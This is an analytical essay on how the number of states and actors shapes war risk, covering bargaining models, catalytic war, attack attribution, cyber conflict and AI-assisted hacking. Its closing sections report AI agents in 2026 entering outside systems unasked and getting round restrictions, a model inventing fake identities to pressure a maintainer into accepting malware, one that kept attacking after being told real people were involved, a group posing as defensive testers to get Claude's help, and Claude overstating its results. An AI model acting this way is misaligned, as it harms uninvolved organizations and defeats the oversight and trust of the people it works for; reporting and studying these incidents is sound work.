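### Wars that no pair would fight

A third state can make war attractive to states that would have stayed at peace if there were only two of them. In *More Dangerous Than Dyads* (2017), the political scientist Max Gallop argued that the usual explanations for war work only when there are two sides. They start from the fact that war harms both sides, so two states that agree about who would win should always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. With three states, there may be no settlement that all of them prefer.

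Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy resources worth 10 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Any division that gives each state more than 40 is better for both than war.

Now suppose that three states are dividing the same 100, and that any two of them can defeat the third nine times out of ten, still at a cost of 10 each. An attack is worth 90 − 20 = 70 to the two attackers together. To prevent every possible attack, each pair's shares must add up to at least 70. Adding the conditions for the three pairs counts every share twice, so peace requires

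2 × 100 ≥ 3 × 70,

which is false. Whatever the division, two of the states could gain by attacking the third, though any two of them alone would have settled.

The result depends on how much states lose by fighting. If each state lost 12 instead of 10, an attack would be worth 66 to a pair, and an equal division would give every pair 66.7, so no pair would gain by attacking. Nuclear retaliation would make the losses far larger, unless the two attackers could destroy the third state's weapons first. Even when a pair would gain by attacking, it may not do so, because the two states have to trust each other not to switch sides.

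Alliances can protect a state against such attacks, but they also help attackers. In *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2015), Jackson and Nei modelled a world in which each state can call on its allies both to attack and to defend. They call a network of alliances stable if no group can gain by attacking anyone and no state wants to add or drop an alliance. If alliances bring only military benefits and take resources to maintain, no network is stable. States drop allies they don't currently need, which leaves some state exposed, and the new alliances that states form for protection create new chances to attack. Trade can make a network stable by giving states a reason to keep allies they don't need for defence.

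Jackson and Nei also found that wars per pair of countries were about a tenth as frequent from 1960 to 2000 as from 1820 to 1959, while trade and alliances became denser. Decolonization accounts for part of that drop, because it added thousands of pairs that were never likely to fight.

Trade with third parties can also make war between two countries more likely. Harrison and Wolf cite a study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, which found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to if they traded more with everyone else. A country that can buy what it needs from far away loses less by fighting its neighbour. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the growth of trade between 1970 and 2000 raised the estimated chance of conflict from 3.7 to 4.5 per cent.

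### Two great powers or many

Most states that have appeared since 1816 could never have devastated the world. The great powers are closer to capable AI actors in that respect, and their number has changed much less than the total number of states. The Correlates of War Project counts between about five and eight great powers for most of the period. Political scientists disagree about whether having more great powers makes peace more secure.

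Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) that war becomes less likely as the number of great powers grows. Two states that oppose each other on one issue are then more likely to need each other on another. Each government must also divide its attention among more rivals. With two great powers, each can give the other its full attention, but with five, each can give an average of only a quarter to each of its four rivals. Deutsch and Singer thought a quarrel needs some minimum share of attention to escalate into war.

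How much divided attention reduces the total risk of war depends on how attention affects the risk between each pair of powers. If a pair's risk is proportional to the share of attention each side gives the other, it falls as 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of powers. But there are also more pairs, so the total risk is still proportional to n, and is 2.5 times as high with five powers as with two. If war requires close attention from both sides, so that a pair's risk depends on the two shares multiplied together, the total risk with five powers is 62.5 per cent of the risk with two, and it stays above half however many powers there are. If war required a strict minimum share of attention, the risk would vanish once every share fell below that minimum. But governments don't divide their attention equally, and a state with ten rivals can still spend most of its time worrying about one.

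Deutsch and Singer expected a system of many great powers to destroy itself in the long run, as wars and alliances eliminated its members. They still thought it more stable than a system of two tightly organized blocs.

Waltz took the other side in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964). He argued that two superpowers know who their enemy is and watch each other everywhere, so neither is likely to make a large gain before the other responds. He saw frequent crises as a sign that they are responding, and preferred them to the neglect that allows a threat to grow. The superpowers are also so much stronger than their allies that neither has to follow an ally into war. Among several great powers, each may leave it to the others to resist an aggressor, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did in the 1930s. Waltz later welcomed an increase in the number of nuclear states, which doesn't contradict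 this argument because a country can have a few bombs without becoming a superpower.

Historical tests have not settled how the number of great powers affects the frequency of war. Singer, Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) studied the period from 1820 to 1965 and found that a greater concentration of military and economic strength among the great powers went with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. Ted Hopf (1991) found little change in the amount of war when sixteenth-century Europe went from several great powers to two, and thought the balance between attack and defence mattered more. The Cold War is the only clear period since 1816 with two dominant powers, and both had nuclear weapons for nearly all of it. The absence of a great-power war in that period could be due to the number of powers, the weapons or luck.

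### How quickly conflict grows with the number of states

If the number of conflicts grows as n^b, where n is the number of states, then b is about 1 when each state adds its own small risk and about 2 when every pair of states does. In Harrison and Wolf's data, the number of disputes rose 5.9-fold while the number of states rose about 4.2-fold, so b is 1.24, or 1.11 if 1991 is excluded. Wars have occurred at a roughly constant rate since the 1820s, so b for wars is close to zero.

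These exponents describe a correlation over time, and much else changed over the same period. Disputes rose from 7.8 a year in the decades before 1914 to 18.9 a year in the period of the two world wars, although the number of states hardly changed. The true exponent is lower than 1.24 if early records missed many disputes, but it could be higher if the early list also missed many states. With 60 states in the first period instead of 45, the same number of disputes would give an exponent of 1.56.

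The record nevertheless does not fit well with a constant risk for every pair of states. Disputes would then have risen with the square of the number of states, or about seventeenfold. Growth roughly in proportion to the number of states fits better, which is what we would expect if each state has a limited number of serious rivals. The flat rate of wars is weaker evidence that extra states are harmless, because nuclear deterrence, trade and the growth of democracy may have reduced the danger of war enough to hide an increase caused by extra states.

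The exponent could also rise, because it depends on how many states can reach each other. With 195 states and the same assumptions about neighbours and great powers, about 1,700 pairs are relevant today, or 9 per cent of the total. Cyber weapons don't require a shared border or a navy. If AI let small states or private groups plan and carry out serious attacks at any distance, as only great powers have been able to, the remaining 17,200 pairs could become relevant.

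Being able to reach another actor is not a reason to attack it, so most of those pairs would remain much safer than neighbours with a disputed border. But if each were a twentieth as dangerous as a pair that is relevant today, they would raise the total risk by half. And because their number grows with the square of n, each additional actor would add more risk than the one before.

So far, longer reach has not had that effect. Harrison and Wolf report that the average distance between countries at war fell from over 5,000 kilometres in the 1950s to under 2,500 in the 1990s, even though aircraft and missiles had become more widely available. One reason may be that most wars are about territory, which a distant state cannot easily occupy. This difficulty would be less of a deterrent to an attacker who wanted only to disable a rival or cause destruction, since neither requires holding land.

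## Catalytic war and attacks blamed on the wrong party

Two states rarely go to war unless they have a quarrel and can reach each other. A third party that wants them to fight can exploit an existing quarrel by attacking one state and making the other look responsible. Cold War strategists called the result a catalytic war, because a catalyst starts a chemical reaction and is left unchanged.

### A war that somebody else wanted

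In the late 1950s, strategists feared that a new nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Herman Kahn reasoned that the instigator would end the war as the least damaged state, and so would gain power relative to the countries that had ruined each other. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) formalized this idea using matrices for each country that covered suspicion, retaliation, destruction, casualties and the usefulness of a catalytic war.

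Many strategists thought catalytic war too dangerous for any government to attempt. Johnson (2021) recounts their objections in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*. The instigator might perish in the war it had started, and a superpower that discovered the plot would almost certainly destroy it. If the instigator valued the superpowers' ruin at 10 and its own survival at 100, even an 11 per cent chance of discovery would deter it, because the expected loss of 11 would exceed the gain of 10. The Nautilus Institute adds that the worry faded in the 1960s as the superpowers became able to retaliate overwhelmingly against a small state, though this fear also gave them a shared reason to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. The threat of retaliation would not deter a group that was indifferent to punishment.

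In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that accidents and mischief don't cause wars by themselves, because the victim still has to decide to attack. A government with second-strike capability can wait for better evidence when a report is ambiguous, and a rival that knows this has less reason to panic. Schelling added that if both sides had put their forces on high alert, neither would want to stand down first even after they had recognized the mistake, so they would need a way to do it together.

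A catalytic war needs an instigator and a pair of rivals. Among n nuclear states there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 ways to fill those roles, which is none with two states, three with three and 252 with nine. A tenth state would add 108. Most of these combinations are implausible, such as Britain tricking Israel into bombing France. A more realistic count multiplies the few pairs that might fight by the number of parties that might want them to. If the dangerous pairs stay the same, risk rises roughly in proportion to the number of possible instigators. An instigator that can fake an attack doesn't need a nuclear weapon, so there could be far more than nine possible instigators.

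### South Africa's bid for a patron

The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in a different sense. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), a state with a catalytic posture threatens to reveal or use its nuclear weapons so that a powerful patron, usually the United States, will step in to protect it. Unlike Kobe's instigator, which hides and wants others to fight, Narang's weak state wants its patron to notice it and end the crisis.

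South Africa planned to use nuclear weapons to get Western governments to come to its aid. In the late 1970s its government feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces, and Cuba had sent thousands of troops to nearby Angola. South Africa later built six bombs and adopted a three-stage strategy. At first it would neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons. If a serious threat developed, it would privately tell the United States and other Western governments about them. If they still didn't help, it would announce the bombs publicly or test one. South Africa apparently never went beyond the first stage. It dismantled the weapons, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed their existence in March 1993.

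South Africa's plan might well have failed. In 1977, Soviet satellites found a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and both pressed South Africa, which abandoned the site. In 1986, the US Congress imposed sanctions over apartheid. A patron that learns of its client's bomb may try harder to remove the bomb than to defend the client. Narang also found little sign that catalytic postures deter conventional attacks.

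Each small nuclear state with a patron adds a way for a local crisis to involve a much larger arsenal, but the patron knows who is asking for help and can refuse. In Kobe's kind of catalytic war, the victim may never learn that a third party was involved, so the danger depends on how well the victim can identify who was responsible.

### Two intrusions and their wrong suspects

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, intruders began breaking into American military computers through Abu Dhabi. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that the Defense Department's investigation, called Solar Sunrise, first blamed Iraq, and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers, two in northern California and one in Israel. The FBI searched the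 Californians' homes on 25 February, about three weeks after the Air Force first noticed the intrusions. Israeli police arrested the third, Ehud Tenenbaum, on 18 March.

Iraq looked guilty because of the timing and the route, but the teenagers don't seem to have been trying to frame anybody. Twenty years later, Russian military intelligence, the GRU, planted false evidence. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Games' website and wireless network. Technicians had most systems working again by the next morning.

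North Korea was an obvious suspect, since it had already hacked Sony Pictures. The attackers used North Korean internet addresses, and part of the malware contained a hidden record of its build tools, which matched the record in a known North Korean program. On 24 February, the *Washington Post* reported that US intelligence blamed the GRU. On 8 March, the security company Kaspersky showed that the record was forged. The malware relied on software that didn't exist when those tools were current. The US Justice Department charged six GRU officers in October 2020, 32 months after the attack.

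In both cases, it took two to six weeks to find the real culprits, and much longer to bring public charges over the Olympics attack. More recently, about a week passed between the end of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding that its own agents had probably carried it out. An investigation of that length is tolerable when the damage is a broken website, but it would be no use to a government that believed missiles were on their way. These cases may also make attribution look more reliable than it is, because a list of corrected mistakes leaves out any attack that everybody still blames on the wrong party.

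### What a clue is worth with 2, 5 or 20 suspects

Suppose there are n suspects, all equally likely to have attacked. The evidence points to the true attacker with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls evenly on the rest, so each innocent suspect has a 0.2/(n − 1) chance of taking the blame. If the evidence points to a suspect called X, Bayes' rule gives the probability that X is guilty:

0.8 / (0.8 + (n − 1) × 0.2/(n − 1)) = 0.8.

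The number of suspects cancels out, so the victim can be 80 per cent confident whether there are 2, 5 or 20.

But with more suspects, the evidence has to be much better to give the same confidence that X is guilty. It can wrongly point to X 20 per cent of the time when there are two suspects, but only about 1 per cent of the time when there are twenty. Investigators often have cruder evidence, such as a server in X's country. Suppose they would find such a clue in 80 per cent of X's attacks and 20 per cent of anybody else's. With n suspects, the probability that X is guilty is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2(n − 1)), which falls from 80 per cent with two suspects to about 17 per cent with twenty.

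Forgery can reduce it further. One of the other suspects, or all of them, might imitate X so well that their attacks point to X as often as X's own do.

| Evidence pointing to X | 2 suspects | 5 suspects | 20 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall evenly on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Crude clue, also found in 20% of others' attacks | 80% | 50% | 17% |
| Errors fall evenly, but one other suspect forges | 50% | 46% | 45% |
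| All the other suspects forge | 50% | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the evidence makes the victim no more confident. But when there are few suspects, a single good forger is enough to cause most of that loss of confidence, and even with twenty suspects, one forger cuts the victim's confidence from 80 to 45 per cent. So the number of suspects who can forge evidence well can matter more than the total number of suspects.

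A larger field of suspects can also prevent mistaken retaliation. Suppose a government retaliates only if it is at least 75 per cent confident. With two suspects and the crude clue, it retaliates against X and is wrong one time in five. With five suspects, it holds back. An unexplained nuclear explosion in an American city in 1955 would have had one plausible suspect, and Washington might have retaliated within hours. Today it would have more reason to hesitate, which would make a catalytic war less likely but also help the real attacker escape punishment.

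### One bold suspect gives cover to the rest

Baliga and colleagues modeled how attackers respond to this hesitation, using one defender and n possible attackers. At most one attacker, determined by chance, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a noisy signal, which may show nothing unusual, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. Retaliation reduces its target's payoff by 1, so an attacker weighs this possible loss against its private benefit from attacking.

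If the defender retaliates against the right party, it gains y. If it hits an innocent party, it gets y − 1, which is a loss. It therefore retaliates against a suspect only if the probability that the suspect is guilty exceeds

1 − y.

At y = 0.25, the defender needs to be more than 75 per cent sure.

One aggressive attacker makes the others bolder because the defender becomes less likely to retaliate against them. Suppose there are two suspects, A and B, and the evidence points to the right one 80 per cent of the time. If they attack equally often, evidence against B means an 80 per cent chance that B is guilty, so the defender retaliates. Now suppose A starts attacking four times as often, making 400 attacks for every 100 by B. The evidence points to B in 80 of B's attacks and, wrongly, in 80 of A's. Evidence against B now means only a 50 per cent chance that B is guilty, and the defender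 no longer retaliates.

B can then attack more often without being punished. Once it attacks three-quarters as often as A, evidence pointing to B is again right 75 per cent of the time, and retaliation becomes worthwhile. A's aggression therefore allows B to triple its attacks if it wants to. B's extra attacks also help A, because the probability that A is guilty when the evidence points to it falls from 94 to 84 per cent.

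The process doesn't escalate indefinitely, because suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack relative to each other. If two suspects both doubled their attacks, each would look at least as guilty as before and face at least as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that their game always has exactly one equilibrium. Still, a new aggressive actor can raise the total number of attacks by more than the number it launches itself, which would not happen if the actors decided independently.

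This is a problem for any policy that deals with adversaries one at a time. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy concentrated on China and Russia. Baliga and colleagues argue that this encourages other attackers, whose activity then makes China and Russia less suspect. In an extension of the model, an attacker that can imitate others does best by copying an aggressive suspect whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. North Korea fitted that description in 2018.

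A reputation for hacking can also protect the state that has it. In the early 2000s, intruders stole Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from American military networks, and investigators traced the attacks to internet addresses in China. The United States did not retaliate, which Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes to doubts about who was responsible. China was such an obvious suspect that anyone might have routed an attack through it to shift the blame.

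### When better detection helps and when it backfires

Better information usually helps the defender. Baliga and colleagues show that deterrence improves if the defender has fewer false alarms, or if it detects more attacks and can identify who carried them out. It also improves if the defender gets better at detecting attacks and stays as accurate at identifying attackers. But a defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party, because the mistaken evidence makes it less sure about the other suspects.

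One of their examples shows how detection can backfire. Iran faces two possible attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the other two-thirds look Israeli. Of Saudi attacks, it misses a third, a third look Israeli, and a third are unmistakably Saudi. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. An attack that looks Israeli is therefore Israeli 76 per cent of the time, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

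Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. The following steps take place:

1. Evidence against Saudi Arabia, once certain, is now right only 38 per cent of the time, so Iran stops acting on it.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity.
3. Some of these extra Saudi attacks look Israeli. Evidence against Israel is now right only 62 per cent of the time, so Iran stops acting on that too.
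4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

After the improvement, Iran detects every Israeli attack but still doesn't deter any of them. Its two rivals together used 65 per cent of their opportunities to attack before the improvement, and now they use all of them.

Better detection can also backfire when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. Finding this code in an attack proves North Korea's guilt, but an attack from North Korean servers without the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States is less willing to respond to it. In Baliga and colleagues' example, this raises the chance of a North Korean attack from 25 to 33 per cent. This happens only if North Korea knows about the discovery. If the United States could keep it secret, the extra information would only help.

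A defender might avoid some of these problems by committing in advance to retaliate more often than it would later want to. Baliga and colleagues find that this reduces every suspect's attacks, but that the best policy may still involve retaliating less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that striking back after every cyberattack could hit the wrong party and start a catastrophic conflict.

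They also find that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence in their model. That result is a poor guide to nuclear policy because the model includes the defender's loss from a mistaken strike, but not a war in which the innocent victim strikes back. If the harm from that war could be a hundred times the benefit of retaliating, the defender would have to be about 99 per cent sure who attacked it, and hardly any of the evidence in the table above would provide that much certainty. A sensible government would then almost never retaliate with nuclear weapons for an attack of uncertain origin. Hidden attackers could rely on this restraint, but it would also make the government hard to provoke into nuclear war.

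### AI and the means to fake an attack

Johnson thinks that AI makes catalytic nuclear war more plausible than it was in Kobe's time. He uses a broad definition, which includes a false warning that leads a nuclear state to strike first because it believes an attack is imminent. The instigator could then be a terrorist or criminal group with no bomb of its own. He describes four imaginary scenarios:

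- A group carries out a cyberattack that each of two nuclear rivals blames on the other.
- During a crisis, terrorists spread fake satellite images of one side moving its mobile missiles.
- A state's proxy flies a swarm of small drones over a rival's territory, and the rival takes it for the start of an attack by the state itself.
- Hired hackers plant a deepfake, a realistic video made with AI, in which one country's commanders plan a first strike on another.

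In each case the victim already expects the worst from its rival and has little time to assess an apparent attack. Johnson reports that operators at NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command, have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of a missile attack. He expects AI to add to the already large amount of data they have to judge, and worries that people will trust automated systems too much. He also thinks the growing number of nuclear rivalries gives instigators more opportunities.

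In 2016, a false news story deceived Pakistan's defence minister, according to Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. The story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and the minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and nothing more came of it. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that deepfakes and false-flag cyber operations have amplified Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) argues that nuclear weapons are as likely to be used by mistake now as they were during the Cold War. It describes how a Soviet warning system reported an American attack in 1983, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false.

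Petrov's alarm was a technical fault, and the Pakistani minister only sent a tweet, so neither case shows that an outsider could get a government to launch missiles. Johnson's scenarios are illustrations, which he suggests testing with war games. He also accepts that attacking a nuclear command network takes detailed knowledge of the target, its backups and its procedures, which puts it beyond most groups. AI may lower that barrier, but it is easier to imagine AI producing a convincing video than corrupting several independent warning systems at once. A government that saw a video of commanders planning a strike would presumably check whether their missiles were moving.

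AI could also help the defender. Some experts Johnson cites expect it to speed up intelligence analysis and reduce information overload, and War on the Rocks notes that it might strengthen second-strike capability. AI could also compare malware with earlier attacks far faster than the analysts who studied Olympic Destroyer did. But the same tools could help a forger copy another group's style more closely. And if AI detected many more intrusions without identifying who was behind them, a defender could end up in the same position as Iran in Baliga and colleagues' example.

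Governments have usually waited or responded mildly when the evidence was uncertain, which is some reason for optimism. The United States didn't bomb Iraq over Solar Sunrise, and nobody attacked North Korea over the Olympics hack. But these attacks killed nobody, so there was little harm in waiting. On 4 August 1964, by contrast, American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats that almost certainly never happened. President Lyndon Johnson announced air strikes that same night, and within three days Congress had authorized him to use force in South-East Asia. A second attack seemed believable because the United States had fought North Vietnamese boats there two days earlier, and an instigator would look for the same conditions.

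The political scientist Johnson proposes several measures that would give governments more time, such as taking missiles off high alert, storing warheads separately from missiles and sharing more intelligence with rivals. He is less hopeful about a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, because it would do little to restrain non-state groups.

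## Cyber conflict among many states, groups and AI agents

Hacking is the closest precedent for a world in which many actors hold an offensive capability. Dozens of states can break into foreign computers, as can criminal gangs and some teenagers. They do it constantly, but nobody has yet caused a catastrophe this way. This record helps show whether attacks increase with the number of attackers, and why so many attacks have done so little damage by Bostrom's standard. It is weaker evidence about actors who could each ruin civilization alone, because no hacker is known to have had that power.

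### More states, but the same four behind most operations

In 2017, the Council on Foreign Relations launched a public list of state-sponsored cyber operations since 2005 (*CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks*). It then suspected sixteen countries of sponsoring them. The first update added Lebanon and Ethiopia (*New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*), and the number of suspected countries later reached thirty-four (Council on Foreign Relations, *Cyber Operations Tracker*). The tracker counted 28 operations for 2017 and 76 for 2019, most of them espionage. The last figure in the series is 147 operations for 2022 (Hoaxlines, *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022*).

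Operations therefore grew about fivefold while the number of suspected states roughly doubled. That is faster growth than a constant risk for every pair of states would produce, but most of it came from states that were already active. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 77 per cent of all the operations on the list, an average of about 25 times as many per state as the other thirty. If the four had the same share in 2022, they carried out about 113 operations that year, four times the world total for 2017.

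Some of it also came from better reporting. The tracker covers only publicly known operations, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that it over-reports attacks on English-speaking countries. The tracker also leaves out non-state groups because the information on them is less reliable. It is even harder to count the states that have offensive cyber capabilities. *The Cyber Arms Watch*, a survey of these capabilities, notes how little is publicly known about them. US intelligence chiefs told the Senate in January 2017 that more than thirty countries were developing them, nearly twice as many as the tracker listed as suspected of using them later that year.

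Government assessments from 2025 also show attacks rising. The US intelligence community, in its annual threat assessment, called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Those it classed as "highly significant" rose from 12 to 18 but fell from 13 to 9 per cent of the total.

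### What the severity record can rule out

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness study cyber conflict between pairs of rival states. Their first dataset covered 2001 to 2011 and recorded cyber incidents in only 20 of 126 active rivalries. In later versions they graded severity on a scale where 10 is an attack that causes mass death, and most incidents fall in the lower half. In *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (2023), Maness, Valeriano and colleagues extended the data to 2020 and concluded that people tend to exaggerate the use of cyber operations.

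EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024), which includes non-state attackers, lists 2,889 incidents between January 2000 and May 2024, none of which was a catastrophe. If every incident had the same chance of becoming one, this record would rule out a chance above about 0.1 per cent per incident at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

But at 119 incidents a year, a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe per incident still allows an annual risk of about 12 per cent. Twenty-four years without a catastrophe would give the same bound without counting incidents. Thousands of minor attacks are evidence about the risk of a rare disaster only if minor and major attacks arise in the same way, and most hackers who steal documents aren't trying to destroy a country.

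### EternalBlue, from one agency to everybody

EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into computers that ran Microsoft Windows, is an example of a capability that spread suddenly. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. After learning that somebody had stolen the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April.

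WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked files and demanded a ransom, struck 28 days later. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. Estimates of the damage run to $4 billion or more, although the attackers collected very little ransom. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. It also used EternalBlue, and it destroyed data on computers in Ukraine before spreading to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at over $10 billion. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence, the agency behind the 2018 Olympics attack, though NotPetya also hit Russia's state oil company.

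Within eleven weeks of the leak, two governments had used a third government's tool to do damage across the world, and at least one of them had harmed far more than its target. But NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was only about 0.01 per cent of world GDP that year. Halving the world's output for over a decade would take about 4,000 attacks of that size every year.

A leaked exploit also differs from a published pathogen genome because it becomes less effective as people patch their systems. A free patch for EternalBlue was available 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, but many organizations hadn't installed it, and much of the damage fell on them.

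The NSA may have lost its monopoly on such tools well before the leak. The security company Symantec found that a group linked to China had used related NSA tools since March 2016, and suggested that the group had copied them from attacks it had observed. Unlike a nuclear bomb, a cyber weapon may reveal its design to the victim when it is used, so each attack can increase the number of actors able to launch the next one.

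### Why nobody has caused a catastrophe

The simplest explanation is that cyber weapons don't destroy much. After a cyberattack, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. Cyber weapons can cause physical damage, as when the Stuxnet program wrecked around a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but they rarely do. This explanation is probably the most important, and AI changes it least, because an AI system that breaks into a power company gains control of the same switches a human hacker would.

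The damage one attack can do also depends on how much software its victims share. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two waves of self-spreading malware that hit software developers in May and June 2026. The first compromised more than 170 packages (reusable pieces of code) with a combined 518 million downloads. If AI systems lead companies to rely on the same few tools, a single flaw could do more harm even if attackers had no better weapons.

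Serious attacks also take a lot of work. In December 2015, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers after spending at least six months inside the networks of three power companies, and the power was back within hours. At that pace, one team would need fifty years to prepare attacks on 300 companies, and it would lose many of its early footholds before it finished. Only a large state was capable of attacks on that scale.

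AI could remove much of this obstacle. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about thirty organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each campaign. If people's time is the limit, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets with that much help from AI. In the simplest model, ten times as many attacks per actor raises total risk about as much as ten times as many actors.

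There are reasons to discount the estimate. It came from the company whose product was involved, and outside researchers complained that the company published too little for them to check it. Claude also exaggerated its findings and claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so people had to verify its results.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over completely. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version did so in six of ten in May. Two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time, so the results are only weak evidence that the newer version is better. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. With a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts would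 have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders on duty. Defenders at a real company might notice the first failed attempt and stop the rest.

Fear of retaliation restrains some attackers. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could count as an armed attack on a member, and no state has openly tested that position with an attack that killed many people. Criminals also respond to pressure. In May 2021, an attack by a gang called DarkSide led an American company to shut the country's largest fuel pipeline. The gang promised to choose its targets more carefully, then said within days that it was disbanding under pressure from the United States. AI could weaken the fear of retaliation if it helped people forge evidence of who was behind an attack more than it helped investigators identify the attacker.

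Voluntary restraint is harder to separate from lack of interest. The 106 rivalries without a recorded incident may include governments that chose not to attack, governments that couldn't, and governments that were never caught. Spies generally want a network to keep running so they can keep reading it, and criminals want victims who can pay. AI wouldn't change those motives, but it could reduce the number of people needed for an attack, and so the number who might refuse to take part or reveal it. GTG-1002 got Claude to help by pretending to do defensive testing. Anthropic could close the group's accounts, whereas a government can't take away a foreign hacker's skills. Developers of open-weight models don't have that control over who uses them.

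Luck has helped too. A British researcher halted WannaCry on its first day by registering a web address he had noticed in its code, without knowing that this would stop the program from spreading. The world can count less on such accidents as the number of attacks grows.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

People who wanted to break in were behind all the attacks described so far. But in 2026 the four largest American developers disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had entered outside systems, though nobody had asked them to attack real organizations. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives most of the dates and numbers, and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* compares the companies' explanations.

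| Developer | Outside systems entered | Cause given | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and others | Agents got round restrictions | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organizations | Misconfigured test | 30 July |
| Meta | One company | Misconfigured test | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | Misconfigured test | 18 September |

Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity by its agents. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) adds that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more cases, and that it still considered the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the worst. Disclosure was often slow. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health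 statistics on 18 June, and the public did not learn of it until the prime minister announced it 98 days later. The portal held no personal records.

Four developers had incidents, but counting these as four independent failures would overstate how many separate things went wrong. The same testing firm, Irregular, ran the evaluations in the Meta and Google cases, and it said that Meta's incident involved a test-environment fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. A single contractor's mistake could therefore lead models from rival companies to attack outsiders at around the same time.

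Critics told the Associated Press that many of these events were security lapses by the companies, and the misconfigured tests support that view. A model told to break into a fictional network may treat a real one as part of the test. Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. The damage was also small. A harmful software package that Anthropic's Mythos 5 published ran on 15 outside systems in the hour or so before its removal, according to SC Media.

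But a lapse in security doesn't explain why a model carried on after it reached outsiders. In another test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic's later review found that the model was very hard to turn away from the attack, even after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real people. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unauthorized actions in security evaluations, so the tendency isn't limited to one developer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions that the research organization METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies earlier in the year.

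### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

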